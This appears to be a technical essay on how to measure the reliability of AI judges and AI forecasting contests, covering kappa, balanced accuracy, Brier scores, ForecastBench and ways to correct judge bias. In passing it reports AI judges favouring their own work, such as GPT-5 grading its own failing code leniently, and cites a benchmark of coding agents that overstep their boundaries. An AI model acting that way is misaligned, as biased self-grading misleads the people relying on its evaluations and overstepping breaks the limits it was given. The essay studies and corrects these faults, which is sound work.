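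The JudgeBench figures have a similar problem. Raw agreement and kappa can't cover the same verdicts, because chance agreement would then have to be 77% for Gemini and 65% for Claude Opus. Two judges that both match one answer key more than 95% of the time must choose the first answer about equally often, so their chance agreement can't differ that much. A judge's own "tie" verdicts may be left out of its raw agreement but counted against its kappa. The numbers would fit if Gemini called ties on about 5% of pairs and Opus on about 2%. Opus would then have picked the correct answer in 94% of all pairs and Gemini in 92%, and Gemini's lead in raw agreement would come from calling more ties.

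This is a guess about the calculation, but organisers of any comparison of judges need to decide in advance how to treat ties, and to calculate every metric on the same set of verdicts.

Rankings by kappa also changed between benchmarks, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the table of ranks shows 15, for Llama 3.3 70B, which came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A small change in kappa could have moved it well down the MT-Bench ranking, where only 3.5 points separated fifth place from seventeenth. JudgeBench spread the same judges over 60 points, so Llama's low rank there is much more reliable. The benchmarks also measure different abilities, since MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the answer people prefer and JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct one.

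### Consistent verdicts that depend on position

Developers sometimes check a judge by running it again to see whether its verdicts change, but an unfair judge that always picked the first answer would pass this check. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge they tested on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Yet its verdict changed in 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

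The paper measures position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and taking the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Qwen scored 0.192 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125, and the paper treats anything above 0.10 as severe. The sizes of these numbers are doubtful, because the position bias of a judge that never calls a tie can be at most half the share of verdicts that change with the order, or about 0.09 for Qwen. Either ties affect the measure or the published numbers are on a different scale. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and for Qwen it is high enough to be a problem on its own.

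Norman and colleagues use their findings to propose a minimum protocol for AI judges. Developers should report kappa (or Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure) alongside raw agreement and treat it as the main result. They should show every pair in both orders, repeat each test at least three times without reusing stored replies, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, they should check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

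These steps take little effort and would catch many bad judges, but they would miss self-preference because the protocol does not compare a judge's errors on its own work with its errors on other models' work. The researchers also switched off or limited reasoning in several newer models so that all the judges ran under similar conditions, and they caution that the results might differ with reasoning on.

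### Correlation and kappa

*Judge's Verdict* had 54 judges score 1,994 answers against reference answers. Three human experts also scored each answer. Thirty-six judges passed the first test, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. The second test compared each judge's kappa with the experts to the experts' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801. Nine of the 36 failed it, including GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

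The second test uses a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the judge's kappa and the human average. Judges with a z-score below −1 failed. The study recalculates the human average for each group of three experts and one judge, so the standard varies between judges. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 and Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754, although a fixed cutoff for kappa would have treated them alike.

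Four judges scored above +1, which means they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. The paper leaves open whether such judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. The explanation could also be purely statistical, because if each expert makes some random mistakes, a judge that makes fewer will agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with one another.

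### When one label dominates

Kappa can also mislead when the correct label is always the same. RewardBench's standard files put the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that picks the first answer 95% of the time is right 95% of the time. Chance agreement is also 95%, so the judge's kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues note that every judge would get 0 on this version. After they put the answers in random order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

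Less extreme cases are common when judges look for rare events. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 replies for safety violations, and 20 of them contain one. The judge catches 90% of violations and clears 90% of harmless replies.

| | Really a violation | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Judge clears it | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 18 + 882 = 900 of the 1,000 replies, so raw agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is each label's true share multiplied by the share the judge gave it, summed over both labels, or 0.02 × 0.116 + 0.98 × 0.884 = 0.869. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.869)/(1 − 0.869) = 0.24. If half of the replies had been violations, the same judge with the same error rates would have had a chance agreement of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.80.

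Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. This is known as the kappa paradox, and it often appears in work on AI judges. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

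However, a low kappa can reflect a real problem with the judge's flags. In the example, 98 of the 116 flags are wrong, which matters to anyone who has to investigate them. Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as the judge, so a value measured on one mix is a poor guide to kappa on another.

Researchers handle the kappa paradox in different ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa on its skewed test sets with raw agreement, Gwet's AC1 and prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which for two labels is twice the raw agreement, minus 1. These measures avoid the paradox, but a useless judge can score high on them. The last column below shows the scores for a judge that clears everything.

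| Measure | 90% judge, half are violations | 90% judge, 2% are violations | Judge that never flags, 2% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When violations are rare, raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 all give a higher score to the judge that never finds one. Kappa ranks the two judges correctly, but its values for the better judge are hard to compare across datasets. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless replies cleared, is the only measure in the table that ranks the judges correctly and stays the same when the proportion of violations changes.

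### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for judges that estimate how often models misbehave. Suppose a model's true violation rate is x, and the judge flags a share T of real violations and a share F of harmless replies. The rate that the judge reports is

y = T·x + F·(1 − x) = F + (T − F)·x

The judge therefore shrinks any true difference between two models by the factor T − F, known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

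One of their examples compares two real judges on 1,000 labelled replies, 83 of which are violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless replies. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B ranks higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and kappa (0.42 to 0.38), but A ranks higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

Judges A and B are about equally good for comparing models with few violations, although Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice. Suppose one model's true violation rate is 5% and another's is 10%. A would report a difference of 3.1 points and B a difference of 2.5. But A's extra false alarms also add random noise. Relative to that noise, the two differences are almost the same size, so both judges would need about the same number of replies to tell the models apart.

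Balanced accuracy still did best in their simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario had five models to rank and three judges with randomly drawn error rates. Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy selected the one that ranked the models best in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common score that ignores correctly cleared cases.

The formula also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, an assumption that self-preference violates. A single balanced accuracy figure would hide GPT-5's leniency towards its own failing code in the unit-test experiment, as would raw agreement or kappa. Organisers can detect this leniency only by calculating the judge's error rates separately for each model whose code it judges.

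## Live forecasting contests, where events supply the answer key

In a forecasting contest, every agent commits to a probability for the same future event, and the outcome determines the scores. These contests therefore depend less on human labels than most of the tests described so far. No agent grades its own forecast or a rival's, so self-preference cannot affect the result.

Forecasts have to be collected before the outcomes are known, or the answers may already be in a model's training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on questions whose outcomes were already known. Large commercial models appeared to beat small ones by 35.8%, but the gap shrank to 8.9% on questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Three live contests collect every forecast in advance, and they differ in how they use the outcomes to rank models.

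### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a contest that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Kalshi users trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. Each day the system adds 20 unresolved events, chosen for popularity, variety and recurring formats. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" contains several yes-or-no *markets*, one for each team.

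GPT-4o then searches the web for relevant news, the system adds the latest Kalshi prices, and every model receives the same information. Differences in the scores therefore come from how the models use the information rather than how well they search.

Each model states a probability for every market, with a short explanation. It forecasts again halfway to the closing time, then halfway through the time that remains, and so on. The researchers discard forecasts from the last three hours, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

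Once an event resolves, the system compares the forecasts with the outcome. The 2025 paper covers 1,367 events with 72,136 markets, or about 53 markets per event, all resolved before 11 October 2025. It averages the Brier score within each event first, so that the events with the most markets don't dominate the results.

The paper reports the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE), both defined earlier, and a simulated betting return. The ECE sorts forecasts into ten groups. To calculate the betting return, an imaginary bettor spends $1 on each market, choosing "yes" if the model's probability is above the market's and "no" otherwise. A winning bet returns $1 divided by the price, and a losing bet returns nothing. An average return of 1 means the bettor breaks even.

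The researchers ranked 23 models and model settings, plus a baseline that repeats the market's probabilities. Here are seven of the 24, with their ranks in brackets.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 (6) |
| Market baseline | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 (10) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 (5) |
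| Grok 4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | 0.884 (14) |

GPT-5 had the best Brier score, o3 the best ECE and Claude Opus 4.1 the best return, although every model lost money.

The return ranking is the least certain of the three. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's average return runs from about 0.89 to 1.08, which includes the average returns of the next 12 forecasters. The interval for its Brier score is three times as wide as GPT-5's, which suggests that Opus forecast far fewer events. If so, the table compares the two models on different questions.

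### How the better forecaster can earn less

Yang and colleagues give an example in which the true probability of an event is 60% and the market price is 50 cents. Model A says 45% and model B says 90%. A is closer to the truth, and its expected Brier score is better:

A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.45)² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.2625

B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

But A's forecast is below the price, so its bettor buys "no" and gets back 0.4 × $2 = $0.80 on average. B's bettor buys "yes" and gets back 0.6 × $2 = $1.20. The return depends only on which side of the price a forecast falls, so a forecast of 51% from B would have produced the same return.

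The paper's appendix subtracts the two Brier scores from 1 and still calls the results, 0.7375 and 0.67, Brier scores. Higher is therefore better in the appendix, unlike in the main results, where lower is better. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check whether higher or lower is better.

Long shots also have a large effect on returns. The University of Chicago reports that o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning a match when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake. A few such results can decide which agent leads on return, and this helps explain the wide confidence intervals.

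Return is a poor measure for comparing forecasting ability because it includes the luck of a few large payouts and ignores how far each forecast was from the truth. It is a reasonable measure for someone who plans to trade on the forecasts.

### Subtracting the market's score

A simpler way to use the market is to subtract each agent's Brier penalty from the market's on the same question. This gives the agent's *edge*, which is positive if it forecast better than the market.

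Let Mᵢ be the market's penalty on question i, and let Bᵢ be the agent's. If all agents answer the same n questions, an agent's average edge is

(1/n) Σ(Mᵢ − Bᵢ) = (average of Mᵢ) − (average of Bᵢ)

The first average is the same for every agent, so ranking agents by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. The edge also shows whether an agent beat the market.

When agents answer different questions, the market's average penalty differs between them, so ranking them by edge can give a different order from ranking them by Brier score. Suppose agent A answers easy questions, on which the market's average penalty is 0.05 and A's is 0.06, while agent B answers hard ones, on which the market's is 0.20 and B's is 0.18. A has the better Brier score, but B has the better edge, at +0.02 compared with A's −0.01.

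*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) makes the same argument and confirms it on 25 rounds of a live contest. In every round, ranking the models by edge gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score. Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, but that shouldn't bias this result, which follows from algebra.

### Foresight Arena

In a contest with a published leaderboard, an organiser could alter forecasts or leave out bad ones after the outcomes are known. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest designed to prevent this. Before the deadline, each agent combines its forecasts with a secret number, computes a short code from them and records the code on a public blockchain. The code doesn't reveal the forecasts, so rivals cannot copy them. After the deadline, the agent publishes its forecasts and the secret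 number, and a program checks that they produce the same code. Changing any forecast would produce a different code.

Five AI agents took part in 50 rounds between January and April 2026. Each round had about seven questions from the prediction market Polymarket, making about 350 across all rounds. All five agents had the same instructions, market data and web search.

The researchers also split each Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty term was 0.250 for every agent because they all forecast the same events.

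| Forecaster | Brier score | Edge over the market | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1945 | +0.0049 | 0.0107 | 0.0653 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1954 | +0.0041 | 0.0123 | 0.0635 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1960 | +0.0034 | 0.0051 | 0.0587 |
| Market prices | 0.1995 | 0 | 0.0079 | 0.0581 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.2010 | −0.0015 | 0.0086 | 0.0585 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.2072 | −0.0077 | 0.0063 | 0.0477 |
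| Random guesses | 0.3384 | −0.1390 | 0.0959 | 0.0091 |

The edge ranks the agents in the same order as the Brier score, as the algebra predicts. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, Opus and GPT-5.2 beat the market by separating likely events from unlikely ones more sharply (better resolution), and Gemini beat it through better calibration. GLM was well calibrated but had the weakest resolution of the five.

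These explanations are less secure than they appear in the table, because the split is only approximate when it groups forecasts that are not identical. GPT-5.2's terms add up to 0.250 + 0.0123 − 0.0635 = 0.1988, not 0.1954. The error of 0.0034 is almost as large as GPT-5.2's lead over the market, and Gemini (0.1964) would rank above GPT-5.2 if the summed terms were used.

### Whether 50 rounds are enough

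Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions it takes to detect a real edge. If b is the market's probability, p is the agent's and X is the outcome (0 or 1), the edge on one question is

(b − X)² − (p − X)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)X

Only X is random. If the event's true probability is q, X has variance q(1 − q) and the edge has variance 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². If events have a 50% chance of happening and the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, about 0.139/e² questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an edge of size e.

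Detecting an edge of 0.02 therefore takes about 350 questions, as many as the 50 rounds supplied. Detecting an edge of 0.005, close to the one observed for Opus, takes about 5,600 questions, or nearly 800 rounds. The researchers think 200 rounds a year is feasible. At that rate, it would take four years, and the models would be long out of date by then.

Separating the leaders from each other is harder still. Opus finished 0.0009 ahead of GPT-5.2. The same formula works for two agents if the rival's forecast replaces the market's. Even if their forecasts typically differed by only 5 points, detecting a true difference of 0.0009 would take about 19,000 questions, or 2,700 rounds.

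So 50 rounds are enough to distinguish the agents from random guessing, but not to distinguish the top three from one another or from the market. GLM's shortfall against the market was borderline significant (p = 0.05), which is weak evidence when five agents are tested. The gap between Opus and GLM is about 2.4 standard errors if their errors are independent, which is suggestive but not conclusive because they are the best and worst of five.

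Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the ranking, but it makes it easier to judge how reliable the ranking is. The standard error of Opus's Brier score was 0.0099, while that of its edge was only 0.0036, because the subtraction cancelled out much of the variation between easy and hard rounds.

### ForecastBench and its difficulty adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, whose entrants have not all answered the same questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that each fortnightly round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series such as inflation rates. New models keep joining, while the human comparison group answered only once, in July 2024. This group consists of *superforecasters*, people who made exceptionally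 accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier penalty. For market questions on its main leaderboard, the difficulty is the market's own penalty, so the adjusted score is the edge from the previous example with its sign reversed. The data questions have no market price, so ForecastBench fits a statistical model:

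penalty = forecaster's effect + question's effect + error

Suppose agents A and B share no questions, but agent C answered both sets. On A's questions, A scored 0.09 and C scored 0.10. On B's questions, B scored 0.15 and C scored 0.20. A has the better (lower) raw score, but it beat C by only 0.01, while B beat C by 0.05. Because C did worse on B's questions, the model estimates that they were harder and ranks B first.

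This assumes that a hard question is harder by the same amount for everyone. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the equivalent assumption for market questions, using 423,396 forecasts. When the market's penalty rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. Forecasters who get questions that are hard for the market therefore tend to look better than they should. But Dominus estimates that the mix of questions shifted the result for the superforecasters by less than 0.001.

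ForecastBench then converts the average score into a "Brier Index", where higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds note in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that converting scores to the index does not change the ranking, because the conversion comes after the averaging. But the conversion makes the index not strictly proper. On a single question, the index is a linear score, which rewards exaggeration, although the distortion becomes very small over hundreds of questions.

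The index can also change when nobody's forecasts have. Before converting the adjusted score to an index, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions. On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' average penalty was 0.0173 lower than the market's. In August 2026 the average difficulty was 0.0769, which gives them a score of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports an April index of 80.3 for the same forecasts. It was higher because the average question was easier then. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

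### The 2026 standings

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entrants. Neither its accuracy (p = 0.41) nor that of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16) differed significantly from the superforecasters'. The superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, according to the AI company Lightning Rod. Cassi's system was ahead of them on market questions, and by August it led 76.6 to 75.6 on those questions.

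Finding no difference between two forecasters doesn't show that they are equal, particularly with 57 resolved market questions on the human side. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that people and machines answered different questions two years apart, and that testing many systems every two weeks makes one likely to eventually pass the human mark by luck. These are fair objections, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

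Comparing the entrants with the market avoids the two-year gap. Dominus tested 527 entrants and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of tests, it found none that demonstrably beat that price. The standard is demanding because the price in the entrants' prompts was ten days older, though entrants with web access could have looked up the current one.

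Showing entrants the price also makes it hard to tell forecasting from copying. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. ForecastBench's own test models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, according to Dominus. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

A model that copies a good market price gets the same Brier score as one that reaches the same number by its own research. Vaticinus Research tried to measure what a forecast adds to the price by predicting outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together. Adding a leading model's forecast improved the log score by only about 0.001 on average, compared with about 0.09 for superforecasters in the one round with human data. This measure is too noisy to rank individual models, but it supports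 the view that most of them score well on market questions because of the market price.

### What these contests cannot score

Waiting for outcomes delays the results. ForecastBench keeps new models off its leaderboard for 50 days, so GPT-5, which first took part at the end of August 2025, was not due to appear until 20 October. Some questions take years to resolve, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. Slides from ForecastBench (2025) describe a stopgap that scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast. Until such a question resolves, models score better by agreeing with the crowd, so the answer key is not independent of other forecasts.

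Related questions also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Li gives the example of two Kalshi markets, one on whether Bitcoin will be above $100,000 and the other on whether it will be above $100,500, which will nearly always have the same outcome. Prophet Arena's 72,136 markets therefore amount to far fewer independent tests. Foresight Arena's required sample sizes are calculated for independent questions, so related questions would raise them.

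ForecastBench's yes-or-no format excludes numerical estimates and questions with several possible answers, although the institute planned to add questions about ranges of values in the autumn of 2026. A larger gap is that forecasting contests can't assess qualities that no later event will settle, such as whether an essay is well argued or a summary is clear.

Prophet Arena ran into this problem with the explanations that accompany its forecasts. Yang and colleagues had an AI judge score five models' explanations from 1 to 5 on criteria such as use of evidence and soundness of reasoning. GPT-5 came first, as it had on the Brier score. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second for its explanations but fourth of the five on the Brier score. The outcomes cannot show whether Gemini reasoned well and was unlucky or the judge overrated its reasoning.

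## Tests of methods for holding evaluators to one standard

A judge has to assess work when no later event will show how good it is. To make judges treat every author alike, organisers can fix the rules in advance, hide who wrote what, bar authors from grading themselves, replace one judge with a panel, or correct the verdicts using human labels. Each method deals with a different fault, and some create new ones.

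### Fixing the metric and the rubric in advance

An organiser who picks the metric after seeing the results can also pick the winner, as the ten-question example showed. Announcing the metric, the rubric, the judge and how ties are handled beforehand prevents this and takes almost no effort.

A shared rubric only holds judges to one standard if they follow it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) tests this by measuring schematic adherence, which is how well a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the separate criteria. If a judge scores answer X above answer Y on all three criteria in a rubric but prefers Y overall, something outside the rubric must have decided the verdict. The study found that many widely used judges do not apply their rubrics faithfully, and that converting their verdicts into Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings hides the problem by producing an orderly ranking.

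Even a fixed rubric can be bad. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 AI evaluators that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of their flags pointed to a real failure. The company softened the rubrics, chose the judge model separately for each evaluator, and flagged a case only if it failed every one of several repeated runs. Precision rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures.

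That set provides little evidence about milder failures, which a unanimity rule can easily miss. A judge that notices a subtle failure in 70% of independent runs will notice it in three out of three runs only 34% of the time. For a contest, it makes sense to revise the rubric on trial data that includes subtle failures, then freeze it before the real answers arrive.

### Instructions that remove a bias

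Many rubrics tell the judge to ignore length, formatting or other surface features. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine debiasing strategies on five judges. The largest significant gains in agreement were 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were not significant. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones, so an instruction to mark down long answers could help those three models and make Claude worse.

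A stricter instruction can also stop a judge from detecting real differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested this with citations, using pairs of answers that had the same content but adding source labels and similar decoration to one of them. The right verdict was therefore a tie. With an ordinary prompt, on one dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Increasingly strict prompts, the last of which required ties, moved the judges towards the right verdict.

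The researchers then used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the decorated one left out or weakened a necessary step in its reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. With the ordinary prompt, Claude and GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time. With a prompt that put correctness first, that rate fell to 71.5% for Claude and 79.0% for DeepSeek. With the strictest prompt, it fell to 11% for Claude, 15% for DeepSeek and 2% for GPT-5.5, and nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

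If a tie counts as half a win, Claude's verdicts under the strictest prompt would cut the better author's win rate from 100% to about 56%. A check for citation bias alone would miss this drop, because the answers decorated with citations almost never won. A check on plainly wrong answers would also miss it, because the judges still rejected those at least 93% of the time.

The strictest prompt was a stress test that should not be used in practice, but the next strictest also caused losses, and many organisers would find its instruction reasonable. These losses also varied by judge, so two judges given the same prompt were not applying the same standard.

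Splitting the work into two steps recovered most of the lost distinctions. One call rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and gaps, and another compared the records. Five judges then preferred the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. This cost more than five times as much as a single call, at about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The rewriting step notes missing support, so it does part of the judging, and its errors carry over into the comparison.

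A tie can be a reasonable verdict. On another 100 pairs, where one answer was only slightly more specific, the annotators also mostly called a tie. Organisers therefore need to test a debiasing prompt on two sets of pairs before adopting it, one with answers of equal quality and one with real but modest differences.

### Hidden names, shuffled order and outside graders

Hiding names and showing each pair in both orders take little enough work to do every time. Neither affects a judge's style bias, which was the larger problem in Soumik's tests. On the study's scale, position bias was at most 0.04 for any judge, while style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 and mostly favoured formatted text over plain prose.

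Barring authors from grading themselves goes further, but the result depends on who replaces them. Suppose 50% of author A's answers are good and 55% of author B's are. When A is the judge, it passes 90% of good answers from anyone. It rejects 80% of B's bad answers but only 60% of its own. The pass rates it reports are

A: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 65%

B: 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 58.5%

The weaker author comes first. If an outside judge passes 90% of each author's good answers and rejects 80% of the bad ones, the reported rates are 55% and 58.5%, which ranks the authors correctly.

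But suppose A still grades B's work and an outside judge grades A's. If the outside judge is lenient and rejects only 60% of anyone's bad answers, A still gets 65% and B still gets 58.5%. The ranking is as wrong as before, even though no judge has favoured itself. Barring self-grading therefore works best when the same outside judges grade every author. These judges also need to be unrelated to the contestants, which organisers often cannot check.

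### Panels of judges

Verga and colleagues reported an early result in favour of panels in 2024. According to *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they found that averaging the scores of several smaller models could outperform a single larger model at a lower cost.

Their own experiments at the bank Wells Fargo show that a simple average is not always best. They had ten models score both summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, then compared the scores with human ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. Here are the results for the completeness of answers on three datasets.

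| Dataset | Average of all ten judges | Best single judge | Jury-on-Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| ASQA | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| QASPER | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The plain average did worse than the best single judge on all three datasets. However, the best judge was a different model each time, and an organiser without human labels would not know which one to pick.

Li and colleagues propose Jury-on-Demand, a method that tries to predict which judges will be reliable for each answer. For every judge, they trained a small statistical model on human scores. The model uses features such as the length, vocabulary and topic of the texts to estimate how likely the judge is to come close to the human score. The system then picks the judges with the highest estimates and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

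The method that changes the panel of judges for each answer reached a tau of 0.68 on whether answers were grounded in the retrieved documents. This compares with 0.65 for a fixed panel with weights fitted to human scores, 0.63 for the best single judge, and 0.58 for a plain average. Much of the gain over a plain average therefore came from using human scores to weight the judges, and a smaller part from changing the panel for each answer. On QASPER, the method's lead over the best single judge was only 0.01, far less than the variation between runs.

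Changing the panel for each answer also conflicts with holding authors to a common standard. The choice of judges depends partly on the answer's length and style, so an author who writes long answers may face a different panel from one who writes short ones. If one panel is more lenient, the authors it judges have an unfair advantage. Agreement with human scores across all answers would not reveal this, so organisers who use such a method to compare authors should also check its errors separately for each author.

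Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If n judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. The correlation that matters is between their errors, because two judges who are usually right will also usually agree, and separating the two cases takes some correct verdicts.

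The voting rule also affects how much influence a biased judge has. A majority vote limits that judge to one vote, which helps explain why a five-family panel reduced GPT-5's self-preference on unit tests. Under MagicSchool's rule, a case fails only if every vote is a fail, so in a contest a single judge that favoured its own work could save it from failing.

### Correcting verdicts for a judge's errors

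Organisers can keep an imperfect judge and correct its results by measuring how often it is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for diagnostic tests. The formula needs two rates, which come from answers that people have also labelled. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it rejects.

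The pass rates worked out above for A and B each combine good answers that the judge passed with bad ones that it passed. Working backwards from such an observed rate to the true one gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% reports a pass rate of 48% for an author whose true rate is 30%. The formula gives (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30. It requires a judge that is better than chance, because the two rates add up to 1 for a judge that ignores quality, which makes the denominator zero.

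The correction still works if the agents being tested are better or worse than those in the labelled set. *Prediction-powered inference*, a common alternative, can fail here. In its simplest form, it adds the average gap between human and judge in the labelled set to the judge's new result. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If half of the labelled answers are good, it passes 55% of them, which is 5 points too many. If 80% of the new answers are good, it passes 76%, which is 4 points too few. Prediction-powered inference subtracts 5 points and gives 71%, while the correction gives the true figure of 80%.

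### Why one correction for every author is not enough

The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the new ones. Self-preference breaks this assumption whenever the labelled set mixes authors. In the example of A and B, the judge's specificity is 60% for A's work and 80% for B's. If people label equal numbers of bad answers from A and B, the pooled specificity is 70%.

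| | Author A | Author B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 55% | B |
| Judge A's verdicts, uncorrected | 65% | 58.5% | A |
| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 70% | 58.3% | 47.5% | A |
| Corrected with separate specificities of 60% and 80% | 50% | 55% | B |

With the pooled rate, A's result is (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 58.3% and B's is (0.585 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 47.5%. A still leads incorrectly, and its lead grows from 6.5 points to 10.8. With separate rates, A's result is (0.65 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 50% and B's is (0.585 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 55%, which are the true figures.

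A pooled correction, which applies one formula with one set of error rates to every author, could not have put B first. It subtracts the same number from every author's result and divides by the same positive number, so it preserves the order even when the judge is biased. It also widens every gap, because the divisor is less than 1 for an imperfect judge. Holding authors to a common standard has to mean using the same procedure for each, in which people label some of the author's answers and the organisers estimate the judge's errors for that author separately.

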